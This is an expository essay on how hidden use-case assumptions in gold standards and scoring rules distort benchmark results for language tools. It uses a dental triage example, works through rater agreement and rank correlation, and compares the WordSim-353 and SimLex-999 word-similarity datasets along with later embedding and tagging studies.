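# How Hidden Use-Case Assumptions in Gold Standards Distort the Judgement of Language Tools

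## What a gold standard is and where its purpose enters

In language technology, a gold standard is a set of items with human-approved answers that researchers use to score a tool. The items may be words, sentences, online comments or exam questions. The tool may be a translation program, a grammar checker, a chatbot, or a component of one of these. A gold standard and a scoring rule together make a benchmark for comparing tools. Researchers use the scores to choose methods, and buyers use them to choose products.

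Building a gold standard requires choices, and each choice suits some use cases better than others. A tool's use case is the job it has to do, the people it does it for, and the errors that matter to them. Builders often have one use case in mind but do not write it down. Some have none in mind, but their choices still favour certain uses. Someone who sees only a tool's final score cannot tell which uses it applies to.

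### From items to a score

Building and using a gold standard usually takes four steps. The builders first collect items. Next, they write annotation instructions for the raters, the people who supply the answers, and usually send each item to more than one rater. They then merge the raters' answers into one gold answer per item, by majority vote, by averaging, or by having an expert settle disagreements. Finally, they run a tool on the items and compute a score by comparing its output with the gold answers.

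Suppose a dental practice wants software that flags urgent messages from patients. The receptionist wants to use it in the morning to see which messages to answer first. The dentist on call wants to use it at night as an alarm that rings only when a patient cannot wait. The receptionist builds the practice's only gold standard.

The receptionist's purpose shapes the gold standard in four places. The first is the choice of items, 100 messages from last month's office hours, which include many bookings and bills but almost none of the messages people send at three in the morning with a swollen jaw. The second is the instructions, which ask raters to mark a message as urgent if the patient needs a reply today. Someone who has to move a nine o'clock appointment needs a reply today, but that is no reason to wake a dentist. The third is the form of the gold answer, a plain yes or no, which is enough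 to sort messages into two piles in the morning but doesn't distinguish a knocked-out tooth from a lost filling. The fourth is the scoring rule, the share of messages that the software labels correctly, which gives a missed emergency the same weight as a false alarm. The receptionist can accept either error because every message will be read by ten anyway. At night a patient may lose a tooth because of a missed emergency, yet if only five of the 100 messages are urgent, software that never rings the dentist scores 95 per cent.

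These choices suit the morning queue, but they cause a problem when the dentist on call takes the score as a reason to trust the alarm.

In real benchmarks the original purpose can be harder to spot, because items are often reused from other sources. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that the writers of a calculator-free exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on their questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, counts choosing the target users, along with the tasks and scoring metric, among the high-stakes decisions in building a benchmark.

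### Agreement between raters

Builders commonly report how far their raters agreed. The raw percentage is a poor guide, since raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One of them uses "statement" for 30 utterances and the other for 40. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the items. Cohen's kappa, a widely used coefficient, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters reached:

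kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here that is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one answer dominates. If both raters put 95 per cent of items in one category, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so 90 per cent agreement looks high but is slightly below chance. The dental messages have this imbalance, with five urgent ones in a hundred.

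Even a high kappa establishes only reliability, meaning that the raters are consistent. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer that repeats its readings to within 0.1°C with an infrared one that varies by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if the factory had printed its scale two degrees too high, it would repeat the wrong temperature just as consistently. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity. When raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme does not fit the data, but consistent raters may simply share a prejudice.

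Raters may also share an instruction sheet. Builders can raise agreement by tightening the instructions, but this can make the gold standard worse. Raters told to mark every message that contains the word "pain" will agree almost perfectly, but only about which messages contain that word. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. Two raters with the same instructions are using nearly the same method. If the instructions suit the wrong use, all the raters' labels will too.

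### What rank correlation rewards

When raters give degrees instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often compare how the raters and the tool rank the items. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, describes this procedure for word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from which words appear near each other in text. A rater might give *cup* and *mug* 0.8 out of 1 because they are near-synonyms. The researcher then uses the vectors to calculate a separate score for how close the two words are. After doing this for a list of pairs, such as the widely used WordSim-353, the researcher computes how well the two sets of scores match, often with Spearman's rank correlation, rho.

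To get rho, the researcher ranks the items once by the gold ratings and once by the tool's figures, takes the difference between the two ranks for each item, squares the differences and adds them up. With n items and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orderings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. (With ties, researchers give the tied items their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.)

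Suppose five dental messages, in true order of urgency, are about a knocked-out tooth, a swollen jaw, a lost filling, a sensitive tooth and a bill. If the software swaps the first two, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the last two also gives 0.9. If the software puts the knocked-out tooth last and keeps the rest in order, one message moves four places and four move one, so the sum is 20 and rho is 0. Putting the question about the bill first and keeping the rest in order also gives 0.

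So rho is high when the whole list is well ordered. Because rank differences are squared, one large displacement lowers rho more than several small ones, wherever in the list it occurs. The gaps between ratings don't matter either. Two items that the raters thought nearly equal count the same as two they thought very different, as long as the order is right. This is a defensible measure for a receptionist who will work through the entire queue. But a night alarm depends on the top of the list and on a threshold, and rho gives no extra weight to the top and doesn't take a threshold into account.

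### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Intrinsic evaluation compares a component's output directly with human judgements. Extrinsic evaluation uses the component in a larger task and scores it by how well that task goes. For the dental software, an extrinsic evaluation would check whether emergencies reach a dentist sooner once the alarm is on.

The computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones drew the distinction more carefully in a 1996 book with J. R. Galliers. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of one of her workshop talks, quotes the book at length. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective, and extrinsic criteria to its function within a set-up, which is the system plus the setting in which people use it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can touch it up is an extrinsic one. If we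 treat the program and its editors as one system, the extrinsic question becomes whether the finished text is good enough for some purpose, such as scanning the literature of a field. The summary comes close to describing a hidden purpose when it notes that an internal objective presupposes an environment, which the evaluation then ignores.

Extrinsic evaluation restores some of the environment, but not necessarily enough. Resnik and Lin (2010) consider a language analyser inside a search engine and observe that even the quality of the search results may not closely reflect quality in the real world. One remedy they discuss is a laboratory test in which real users look up the answers to set questions, and the experimenter can also record how long they take and how satisfied they are. Somebody still has to choose the larger task in which the tool is tested. Bakarov reports that word vectors'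 scores on different larger tasks do not correlate with one another, and concludes that extrinsic methods cannot provide a single overall score.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in testing people long before anyone scored software. They call the quality a test is meant to measure a construct. Anxiety and intelligence are constructs, and so is urgency in the dental case. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that quality.

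The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave it its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They meant it for qualities that no outside criterion or agreed body of content fully defines. In their invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. As a prediction of sweating, that figure needs no interpretation. But if someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, we need more evidence to choose between that and other interpretations, such as academic ambition. The test also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, so the ambition interpretation looks weak.

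Several kinds of evidence go by names of their own:

- **Content validity** means that the items sample the whole range that matters. The receptionist's messages lack it for night use, because they all come from office hours.
- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which a score foretells performance in a stated use. An employer, in Cronbach and Meehl's example, does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about.
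- **Convergent validity** means that different ways of measuring the same quality agree, as when urgency labels based on the text of messages match what dentists find once the patients are in the chair.
- **Discriminant validity** means that the measure does not follow measures of other things too closely. Urgency labels that rise with the number of exclamation marks may be measuring temper.

Campbell and Fiske, who made the terms "convergent validity" and "discriminant validity" standard, found an embarrassing discriminant failure when they reanalysed data on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of the subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while the sense-of-humour subtest correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of a test of mental alertness. The data gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate quality.

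Cronbach and Meehl also warned in 1955 that the measure used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. They imagined a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" were used to check a new test. When questioned about one patient rated as rigid, the psychiatrist conceded that the patient was rather easy-going. The patient had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that decided the rating. Gold answers are measurements of this kind too. Raters notice certain things, under certain instructions, and what decides their answers may be irrelevant to the person who later relies on the tool.

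A scheme from social science, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies to AI evaluation, helps to locate the slip. People start with a loose background concept (urgency), define it more precisely as a systematised concept (the patient needs a reply today), build an instrument (the 100 labelled messages) and obtain measurements. The receptionist and the dentist on call share the loose concept but define it differently at the second stage. If the benchmark is then released as "urgency", people see only the loose word. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, builders of AI benchmarks still mostly fail to define their concepts clearly or to support them with evidence of construct validity.

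### Valid for what

Later testing theory attributed validity to how people use scores rather than to the test itself. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes it as a property of the meaning of scores and of the actions that follow from them. A test may miss part of the construct, or something irrelevant to the construct may raise or lower scores. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the use. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with demanding reading passages. Anyone who interprets the scores as knowledge will rate poor readers too low. If the scores serve only to predict performance in work that requires reading, the reading demand is relevant and the same items are suitable.

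Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure of writing out the argument that leads from the answers to the intended use and checking each claim in it. More ambitious claims need more support, and evidence for an interpretation does not automatically support a use based on it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises Kane's chain as running from performance to score, from score to similar tasks, from similar tasks to the real domain, and from there to a decision. In the dental practice, the argument would be that the software gets a high score on 100 office-hours messages, that it would probably do about as well on other office-hours messages, that it would do as well at night, and that the dentist can therefore switch on the alarm and go to sleep. The first two claims may be sound, and a larger sample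 of office-hours messages would strengthen them, but it would not support the third.

Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself. For them, a test is valid if differences in the quality being measured cause the differences in scores. This dispute matters less for gold standards than it might seem, because even under that definition somebody has to specify which quality is being measured, and "needs a reply today" and "cannot wait until morning" are different qualities.

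### Other ways for a benchmark to go wrong

Benchmarks also mislead for reasons unrelated to purpose. Some gold answers are simply mistakes that the rater would correct after rereading the same instructions. Test items can also leak into a language model's training data, so that the model has already seen the answers. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material raises this risk. Messick described a human equivalent, in which a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece.

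A wrong label is not always easy to tell apart from a hidden purpose. When two raters disagree about a message, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have had different uses in mind, and the label alone does not show which. Builders can correct wrong labels and replace leaked items with new ones of the same kind, but neither remedy addresses a hidden purpose. Suppose the dental practice does both and now has 100 correctly labelled messages that no software has seen, all from office hours and all sorted by whether the patient needs a reply today. The dentist on call would still know very little about how well the software handles messages that arrive at night.

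## Word pairs that are similar and word pairs that are only related

Linguists call any strong connection of meaning relatedness, or association. The words *coffee* and *cup* are related, even though coffee and cups have little in common except that both are physical things. Similarity is likeness of meaning, as between *cup* and *mug*. Similar words are usually related too, but many related words aren't similar.

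Some software needs a measure of similarity, and some needs a measure of relatedness. A search engine may find better pages if it treats *coffee* and *cup* as close, but a thesaurus shouldn't list *cup* as a synonym for *coffee*. For more than a decade, though, researchers often used WordSim-353, a list of word pairs made by people who were building a search engine, to test how well word vectors captured similarity.

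### A list for a search engine

*Placing Search in Context* (Finkelstein, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2001) describes IntelliZap, a search tool made by Zapper Technologies, a company in Tel Aviv. A user marked a word in a document, and the software used the surrounding text to infer what the user was looking for. For example, "jaguar" should return results about cars if marked in an article about the motor industry, but about the animal if marked on a website about endangered wildlife. IntelliZap added keywords from the surrounding text to the query, sent it to several search engines, and reordered the combined results to put those closest in meaning to the user's text at the top.

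To pick keywords and reorder results, the engineers needed a score for how closely two words were connected, which they got by combining two measures. For the first, they sampled about 10,000 web documents in each of 27 subject areas, such as computers and business, and counted how often each word occurred in each area. This gave every word a vector of 27 numbers, and words with similar vectors counted as close. The second measure came from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that arranges words by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of".

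The engineers needed human ratings to decide how much weight to give each measure. The journal version of *Placing Search in Context*, by Finkelstein, Gabrilovich and colleagues (January 2002), describes the test. The engineers listed about 350 noun pairs and asked 16 people to rate the "relatedness" of each pair from 0 to 10. The subject-area measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the average ratings, the WordNet measure 0.39, and a weighted combination of the two 0.55.

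Relatedness was the right measure for this job. The company also tested the whole product, an extrinsic evaluation as defined in the previous section. Twenty-two people searched for information about short encyclopedia texts. When they could type only one keyword into the other search engines, IntelliZap returned clearly more relevant results than Google, its closest rival. With two or three keywords, its lead was not statistically significant. Researchers who later adopted the word list used neither this second test nor the search engine.

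The 2002 paper also offers early evidence of how much a score can depend on the list. The engineers tested their WordNet measure on 30 noun pairs that Miller and Charles had published in 1991, and it correlated with the human ratings at 0.75. On the new list, which included those 30 pairs, the correlation was only 0.39. Missing words explain part of the drop, since 82 of the new pairs had a word that wasn't in WordNet, and without them the correlation rose to 0.47. The rest may be due to the kind of pair, because WordNet is arranged by kinds and parts and so provides little basis for connecting a movie with a theater.

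### How relatedness came to be called similarity

The instruction sheet itself mixed similarity with relatedness. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2015) quotes it. Raters had to give each pair a "similarity score" from 0 ("words totally unrelated") to 10 ("words VERY closely related"). They also had to treat antonyms as similar, on the grounds that opposites belong to the same domain or describe features of the same concept. That rule is sensible for a search engine, because a page about heat may well be useful to someone reading about cold, but it would be strange for a thesaurus.

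In February 2002 the list came out as a free dataset named WordSimilarity-353. On its web page, *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, Gabrilovich (2002) calls the ratings "human-assigned similarity judgements" and offers them for training and testing measures of "semantic similarity", but he also reports that the raters were asked to estimate relatedness. He adds that 13 people rated 153 of the pairs, 16 people rated the other 200, and all of them had near-native English.

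Anyone who read the whole page could find out what the raters had done, but many people seem to have relied on the dataset's name. Hill and colleagues point to papers from 2010 to 2014 that describe WordSim-353 as a similarity dataset, and to others that score tools on both kinds of list without noticing a difference.

The pairs mix similar words with words that are only related. Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, looked at the 174 pairs with above-median ratings, which other researchers had already labelled by relation. Only 17 were synonyms. Another 28 paired a thing with its kind, 30 paired two members of one category, 6 paired a whole with a part, and one paired a word with itself. The remaining 92, more than half, had no closer connection than a shared topic. *Maradona* and *football*, for example, have a rating of 8.62. *Coffee* and *cup*,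 at 6.81, are rated higher than *car* and *train*, so a model that correctly treats coffee and cups as dissimilar scores lower.

This affected how people judged progress. Researchers commonly treat the agreement between human raters as the highest score a tool can reasonably reach. On WordSim-353, the average agreement between two raters is a rho of 0.611, and by 2012 one set of word vectors had reached 0.713. Hill and colleagues admit that it is fairer to compare one rater with the average of all the others, which gives 0.756, but that was still only slightly above the best software. Anyone who took WordSim-353 for a test of similarity could conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Yet no software could produce a thesaurus that people would trust as much as one made by hand.

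### How SimLex-999 separates the two

Hill and colleagues wanted a list on which related but dissimilar pairs would get low ratings. The other gold standards in use at the time didn't provide this either:

- **RG-65**, from 1965, has 65 pairs, and its 15 raters did judge "similarity of meaning". But its low-rated pairs are unrelated as well as dissimilar, so a tool that only detects relatedness can put them in the right place.
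- **MEN** is a much larger list, with 3,000 pairs, and its makers explicitly asked for relatedness. They took the words from a collection of labelled images, so most of them stand for things one can see.
- **The TOEFL questions** come from an English examination for foreign learners. Each of the 80 questions gives a word, such as *levied*, and four possible synonyms. They do separate similarity from relatedness, but every answer is simply right or wrong, so they can't show whether a tool recognises a middling degree of similarity. Baroni and Lenci also found no consistent principle behind the wrong options. Those for *percentage* are close to it in meaning (*volume*, *sample*, *profit*), while those for *annals* are not (*home*, *trail*, *song*).

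Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 from a word-association experiment at the University of South Florida, in which participants saw a word and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. The experiment produced some 72,000 pairs. All of them are related to some degree, so if people rate one low for similarity, the reason can't be that the words are unrelated. The researchers chose 900 of these pairs, with a planned mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives and of concrete and abstract words, then shuffled the words to make another 99 pairs that are unrelated. Nouns make up two-thirds of the finished list.

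The raters were 500 self-declared native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their instructions explained similarity through synonyms and contrasted it with association. Before they started, they had to choose the most similar pair from sets of three pairs, such as *bread* and *butter*, *bread* and *toast*, and *stale* and *bread*. Each person then rated 119 pairs on sliders from 0 to 6, and about 50 people rated each pair. The researchers dropped 99 raters who had failed a check question or whose answers differed too much from the others', and converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 10.

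*Coast* and *shore* have similar scores in the two lists, 9.10 in WordSim-353 and 9.00 in SimLex-999. But *clothes* and *closet* score 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999.

### The same pairs under different instructions

The lists differ in both their pairs and their instructions, so comparing them can't show how much the instructions matter. Hill and colleagues therefore asked another 100 people to rate the WordSim pairs under the SimLex instructions. The mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07, and the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.76.

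A correlation of 0.76 is fairly low for ratings averaged over many people, because averaging largely cancels out individual quirks. Finkelstein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their raters' averages and those of Miller and Charles on the 30 shared pairs. Those 30 pairs may have been easier to rank, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a change of raters alone would not lower the correlation to 0.76.

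Separating the pairs by type gives better evidence. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 for pairs that other researchers had sorted as similar, but at only about 0.37 for pairs that were merely related. The change of raters affected both groups, so it is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The instructions are the more likely cause, and they had the greatest effect on pairs that should be scored differently for a search engine than for a thesaurus.

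### When the winner depends on the list

An invented example with five pairs shows how this can change a comparison between tools.

| Pair | Rank by relatedness | Rank by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| coast / shore | 1 | 1 |
| clothes / closet | 2 | 4 |
| coffee / cup | 3 | 3 |
| car / bicycle | 4 | 2 |
| professor / cucumber | 5 | 5 |

The two orders are the same except that *clothes/closet* and *car/bicycle* are swapped. Suppose model A produces exactly the relatedness order and model B exactly the similarity order. On a relatedness list, A scores 1.0. B has two pairs each two places off, so the squared differences add up to 8, and rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. On a similarity list the scores are reversed, so the choice of list determines which model looks worse.

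A model that makes errors can even outscore a flawless one. Suppose model C follows the relatedness order but swaps the first two pairs. It scores 0.9 on the relatedness list, compared with B's 0.6, but only 0.3 on the similarity list. A thesaurus publisher who saw only the relatedness scores would buy C instead of B.

Hill and colleagues found a reversal of this sort among real word vectors. They compared three sets, all trained on Wikipedia text. Collobert and Weston published the first in 2008. Huang and colleagues trained the second in 2012, using both the words next to a word and the document it appears in. Mikolov and colleagues released the third, word2vec, in 2013, and it soon became very popular.

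| Word vectors | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.098 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.494 | 0.575 | 0.268 |
| Mikolov and colleagues | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.414 |

Huang's vectors are well ahead of Collobert and Weston's on WordSim-353 but well behind them on SimLex-999, where they barely beat a random order. Huang's vectors also do badly on MEN, another relatedness list, so the difference is hard to explain by saying that training on whole documents taught them about topics, and so about relatedness. Hill and colleagues point this out and suspect that the explanation is less simple. Huang's vectors may have suited something else about WordSim-353, such as its particular words.

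The table also limits the argument, because word2vec comes first on all three lists. A large enough difference in general quality can outweigh the difference between similarity and relatedness, and then the buyer's choice of list doesn't matter much. It matters most when the candidates are close, or when one of them is strong only on similarity or only on relatedness.

The vectors also have the most trouble with pairs that are related but dissimilar. When Hill and colleagues kept only the 333 most strongly associated pairs in SimLex-999, word2vec's score fell from 0.414 to 0.260, and the score of Huang's vectors fell to slightly below zero. This is expected, because these vectors are learned from neighbouring words, and words like *coffee* and *cup* often appear together. Vectors that Levy and Goldberg had trained on grammatical relations rather than nearby words did better on these pairs,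 scoring 0.347.

### What SimLex-999 favours

Hill and colleagues correct a real confusion, but their list also suits some uses better than others. They recommend similarity for applications including dictionaries, thesauri, language correction tools and machine translation. They accept that relatedness may work better for sorting texts by topic, or for deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a writer means.

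They also argue that SimLex-999 encourages models with a "different, and arguably wider" range of applications, and that similarity is a good stand-in when nobody knows what the vectors will be used for. Their evidence for the wider range is a list of applications, and they didn't use any of the vectors to build a thesaurus or a translation program. Whether a good score on either set of word pairs carries over to a job such as part-of-speech tagging is a separate question.

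The treatment of antonyms shows the preference most clearly. Among the pairs that Hill and colleagues could match to a relation in WordNet, antonyms had the strongest association, but their average similarity rating was only 1.72, against 7.70 for synonyms. A thesaurus needs this separation between antonyms and synonyms, but a program that gathers everything hotel guests have written about the temperature of their rooms would do better with *hot* and *cold* close together. The search company's odd-looking rule about antonyms would suit that program.

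The SimLex instructions have no rule for members of the same category, such as *knife* and *fork*. Hill and colleagues write that whether such words are similar "seems to be a matter of perspective". The average rating for these pairs was 4.94, almost exactly the middle of the scale. A knife and a fork are much the same to someone arranging a shop into departments, but not to someone who needs to cut a steak. The raters had no particular use to consider, so each had to pick a perspective, and the average doesn't correspond to any one use.

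Avraham and Goldberg (2016) make a related criticism in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task*. They noticed that SimLex raters gave higher scores to a thing and its category (*cat* and *pet*, *winter* and *season*) than to two members of the same category (*cat* and *dog*). Using these ratings as the standard implies that a good model should share this preference, but the relation a model should prefer depends on the task.

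They also object to rating every sort of pair on one scale. *Smart* and *dumb* have a rating of 0.55, and *winter* and *summer* 2.38. Both are pairs of opposites, and the instructions ask for low scores without specifying how low. Elsewhere on the scale, a gap of that size reflects a real difference in similarity, as between *cab* and *taxi* (9.2) and *cab* and *car* (7.42). A model that ranks the two pairs of opposites in the other order loses marks because of an arbitrary choice by the raters.

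### Splitting, re-rating and ranking

Researchers have tried to repair these lists in several ways, of which sorting the existing pairs takes the least work. In *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (2009), Agirre, Kravalova and colleagues divided WordSim-353 into a similarity part and a relatedness part, six years before SimLex-999 came out. Three people labelled the pairs by hand. Similar pairs went into one part, merely related pairs into the other, and unrelated pairs into both. The two parts share 103 pairs, according to R Documentation's *WordSim353*, a help page for the statistics language R.

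Sorting the pairs changes which ones a tool has to rank, but not their ratings. Hill and colleagues object that the ratings in the similarity part still come from people who were rating relatedness. Also, every low-rated pair in that part is unrelated, so a tool that measures only relatedness can get a high score on it. Comparing the scores on the two parts helps, because a tool that does well on the similar pairs and badly on the merely related ones can't be measuring only relatedness. But the comparison doesn't show how well the tool grades degrees of similarity.

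Kliegr and Zamazal collected new ratings instead, for the 2018 paper *Antonyms are similar*. Their page *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability* offers several versions of the WordSim pairs. For one version, raters judged whether the two words were interchangeable. Antonyms can plausibly count as similar on this view, because words like *hot* and *cold* fit into many of the same sentences, whereas SimLex treats antonyms as dissimilar. For another version, online raters followed the original WordSim instructions. This version is a useful control for the re-rating by Hill and colleagues, who changed both the raters and the instructions. There is also a Czech version of the SimLex pairs, rated under the WordSim instructions. With datasets like these, a researcher can keep the pairs the same and test how a change of instructions affects a tool's score.

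Avraham and Goldberg went furthest and redesigned the task. In their scheme, the builder of a dataset first chooses one preferred relation, such as "is a kind of". Raters then see one target word, such as *singer*, and rank a few words that have this relation to it, so they never have to compare *cat/pet* with *winter/season*. Words related to the target in some other way, such as *song*, and random words, such as *laptop*, automatically rank below all the preferred ones.

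The scoring rule gives more weight to comparisons on which more of the raters agreed. Each comparison between two words has a weight of 2 × (share of raters in the majority) − 1, and a model's score is the weight of the comparisons it gets right divided by the total weight. In Avraham and Goldberg's illustration, 90 per cent of raters judged *musician* closer than *person* to *singer*, 80 per cent ranked *artist* above *person*, and 60 per cent ranked *musician* above *performer*, giving weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Ranking *musician* above *song* and above *laptop* counts for 1 each, so the total is 3.6. A model whose only mistake is to rank *performer* above *musician* scores 3.4/3.6, or 0.94, because the raters were divided on that comparison. If its only mistake is to rank *song* above *musician*, it scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72.

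They built two such datasets for Hebrew nouns, one for words and their broader terms and one for members of the same category. The instructions for each included an example to show raters what "similarity" meant in that questionnaire. Word2vec vectors trained on the Hebrew Wikipedia scored 0.72 on the first dataset and 0.86 on the second. The gap was wider, at 0.63 against 0.83, when the vectors had to rank a preferred word above one related to the target in a different way. The datasets contain different words and the second is small, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who needed broader terms for a catalogue would have reason to be more careful with these vectors than someone who needed other members of a category.

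The drawback of Avraham and Goldberg's approach is that each dataset serves only one purpose. Hill and colleagues considered building SimLex-999 around particular relations but decided against it. They argued that a given relation holds between only a few of all possible word pairs, and that whether it holds can be subjective, whereas people can judge the similarity of any two words. That is a fair point for a general-purpose test. But if the similarity of *knife* and *fork* depends on the use, the builder of such a test has to leave the question open or settle it without telling anyone. Avraham and Goldberg require the builder to settle it openly and in advance.

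### The lists in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these lists on much newer systems. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracks when the Pythia and OLMo families of language models learn relations between words during training. It uses WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, and groups both under semantic similarity.

Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, built separate vectors for the same word in different grammatical roles. They tested these vectors on the similarity and relatedness parts of WordSim-353, a division made by Agirre and colleagues. For all 14 grammatical relations tested, the vectors matched the human ratings better on the similarity part. The researchers conclude that the vectors reflect similarity more than relatedness. The gap between the two parts supports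 that conclusion, but the similarity score alone would not, for the reasons Hill and colleagues gave in 2015.

*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) gives the most direct figures for current commercial products. Ranjan tested seven text embedding models, which turn text into a vector and are mostly used in search tools. Because these models are designed for whole sentences, Ranjan tried each word in eight formats, including on its own, with extra spaces, and after short prompts such as "meaning:". The best score on SimLex-999 was 0.692, from a model by the company Cohere. The best scores on WordSim-353 and MEN were 0.811 and 0.855, both from OpenAI's larger model. Older word vectors had scored between 0.37 and 0.48 on SimLex-999. Two SimLex raters agree with each other at 0.67 on average, so by the usual measure the best of these models has passed the human level on this list too. It is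 still below the 0.78 that one rater reaches against the average of the others.

Cohere's model and OpenAI's larger model change places in much the same way as the vectors of Huang and of Collobert and Weston did.

| Input to the model | SimLex-999, Cohere | SimLex-999, OpenAI | WordSim-353, Cohere | WordSim-353, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| "Represent the semantic concept:" and the word | 0.692 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.811 |
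| Best of the eight formats | 0.692 | 0.654 | 0.758 | 0.811 |

This time MEN fits the pattern, since OpenAI's model leads there too, by 0.855 to 0.759. The best-of-eight scores are somewhat too high for both models, because Ranjan chose the best format for each list using the scores on that same list. Across the eight formats, Cohere's model always leads on SimLex-999, while OpenAI's leads on WordSim-353 in five, ties in one and trails in two. With the word alone, OpenAI's lead on WordSim-353 is only 0.008. The reversal therefore holds in most formats, but a buyer who typed a space before each word would not see it.

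Adding "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raises the score of Cohere's model on SimLex-999 from 0.600 to 0.692, the largest gain of any format. On WordSim-353, the same prompt lowers the score from 0.715 to 0.649. Even a developer who had already chosen this model would therefore have to decide which list to trust before keeping or dropping the prompt. Ranjan recommends prompts of this kind for work with single words, but notes that their effect on actual applications is unknown.

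## Choosing word vectors for a tagging task

Hill and colleagues left open whether a good score on a list of word pairs leads to good results in a working program. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo tested this on three tasks in which a program labels the words of a text, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (2016). SimLex-999, which Korhonen had helped make, was the only list that predicted the results well.

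In the mid-2010s, tagging programs usually took word vectors as input, and developers had many sets to choose from. Scoring a set against a word list takes much less time than training and testing a whole program with it, so developers often relied on the lists. They assumed that the list scores predicted how well the vectors would work for their task.

### Nine sets of vectors and three tasks

Chiu and colleagues used word2vec to train nine sets of vectors on the same 3.8 billion words of English, more than half of them from Wikipedia. The sets differed only in the context window, which is the number of words on each side of a word that the program uses to learn that word's vector. The windows were 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 16, 20, 25 and 30 words. The researchers then scored each set on ten lists, two of which were the similarity and relatedness parts of WordSim-353.

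They also tried each set in three tasks. Part-of-speech tagging labels every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and its score is the share of correct labels. Chunking divides sentences into short phrases, such as *the old telescope*. Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. The last two tasks are scored with an F-score, which is high only if the program finds most of the phrases or names and most of what it finds is correct.

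A small neural network did all three tasks. It read five words at a time, and its only information about each word was the word's vector and capital letters. Chiu and colleagues copied the design from Collobert and colleagues' 2011 network but kept the vectors fixed, whereas the original network adjusted them while it learned the task. Keeping them fixed lowered the scores somewhat but made the differences between the sets easier to see.

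### What a wide window adds

Chiu and colleagues explain the effect of the window with a sentence from Levy and Goldberg's *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". With a window of 1, the program learns about *discovers* only from *scientist* and *star*, but with a window of 3 or more it also learns from *telescope*.

The words right next to a word depend heavily on its grammatical role. *Observes* and *photographs* could replace *discovers* between *scientist* and *star*, so a narrow window gives these three verbs similar vectors. Words further away depend more on what the text is about. *Telescope* and *astronomer* appear in the same articles as *discovers*, so a wide window brings their vectors closer to that of *discovers*, even though they are nouns. That may help a search engine, but a part-of-speech tagger has to distinguish nouns from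 verbs.

When Levy and Goldberg trained word vectors with a window of 5, the five words closest to *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, all came from those books, including *Dumbledore* and *Snape*. With a window of 2, the closest words included other fictional places, such as *Sunnydale* and *Blandings*. For *Florida*, the wider window gave mostly cities in Florida, while the narrower one put *Alabama* and *Texas* among the top five.

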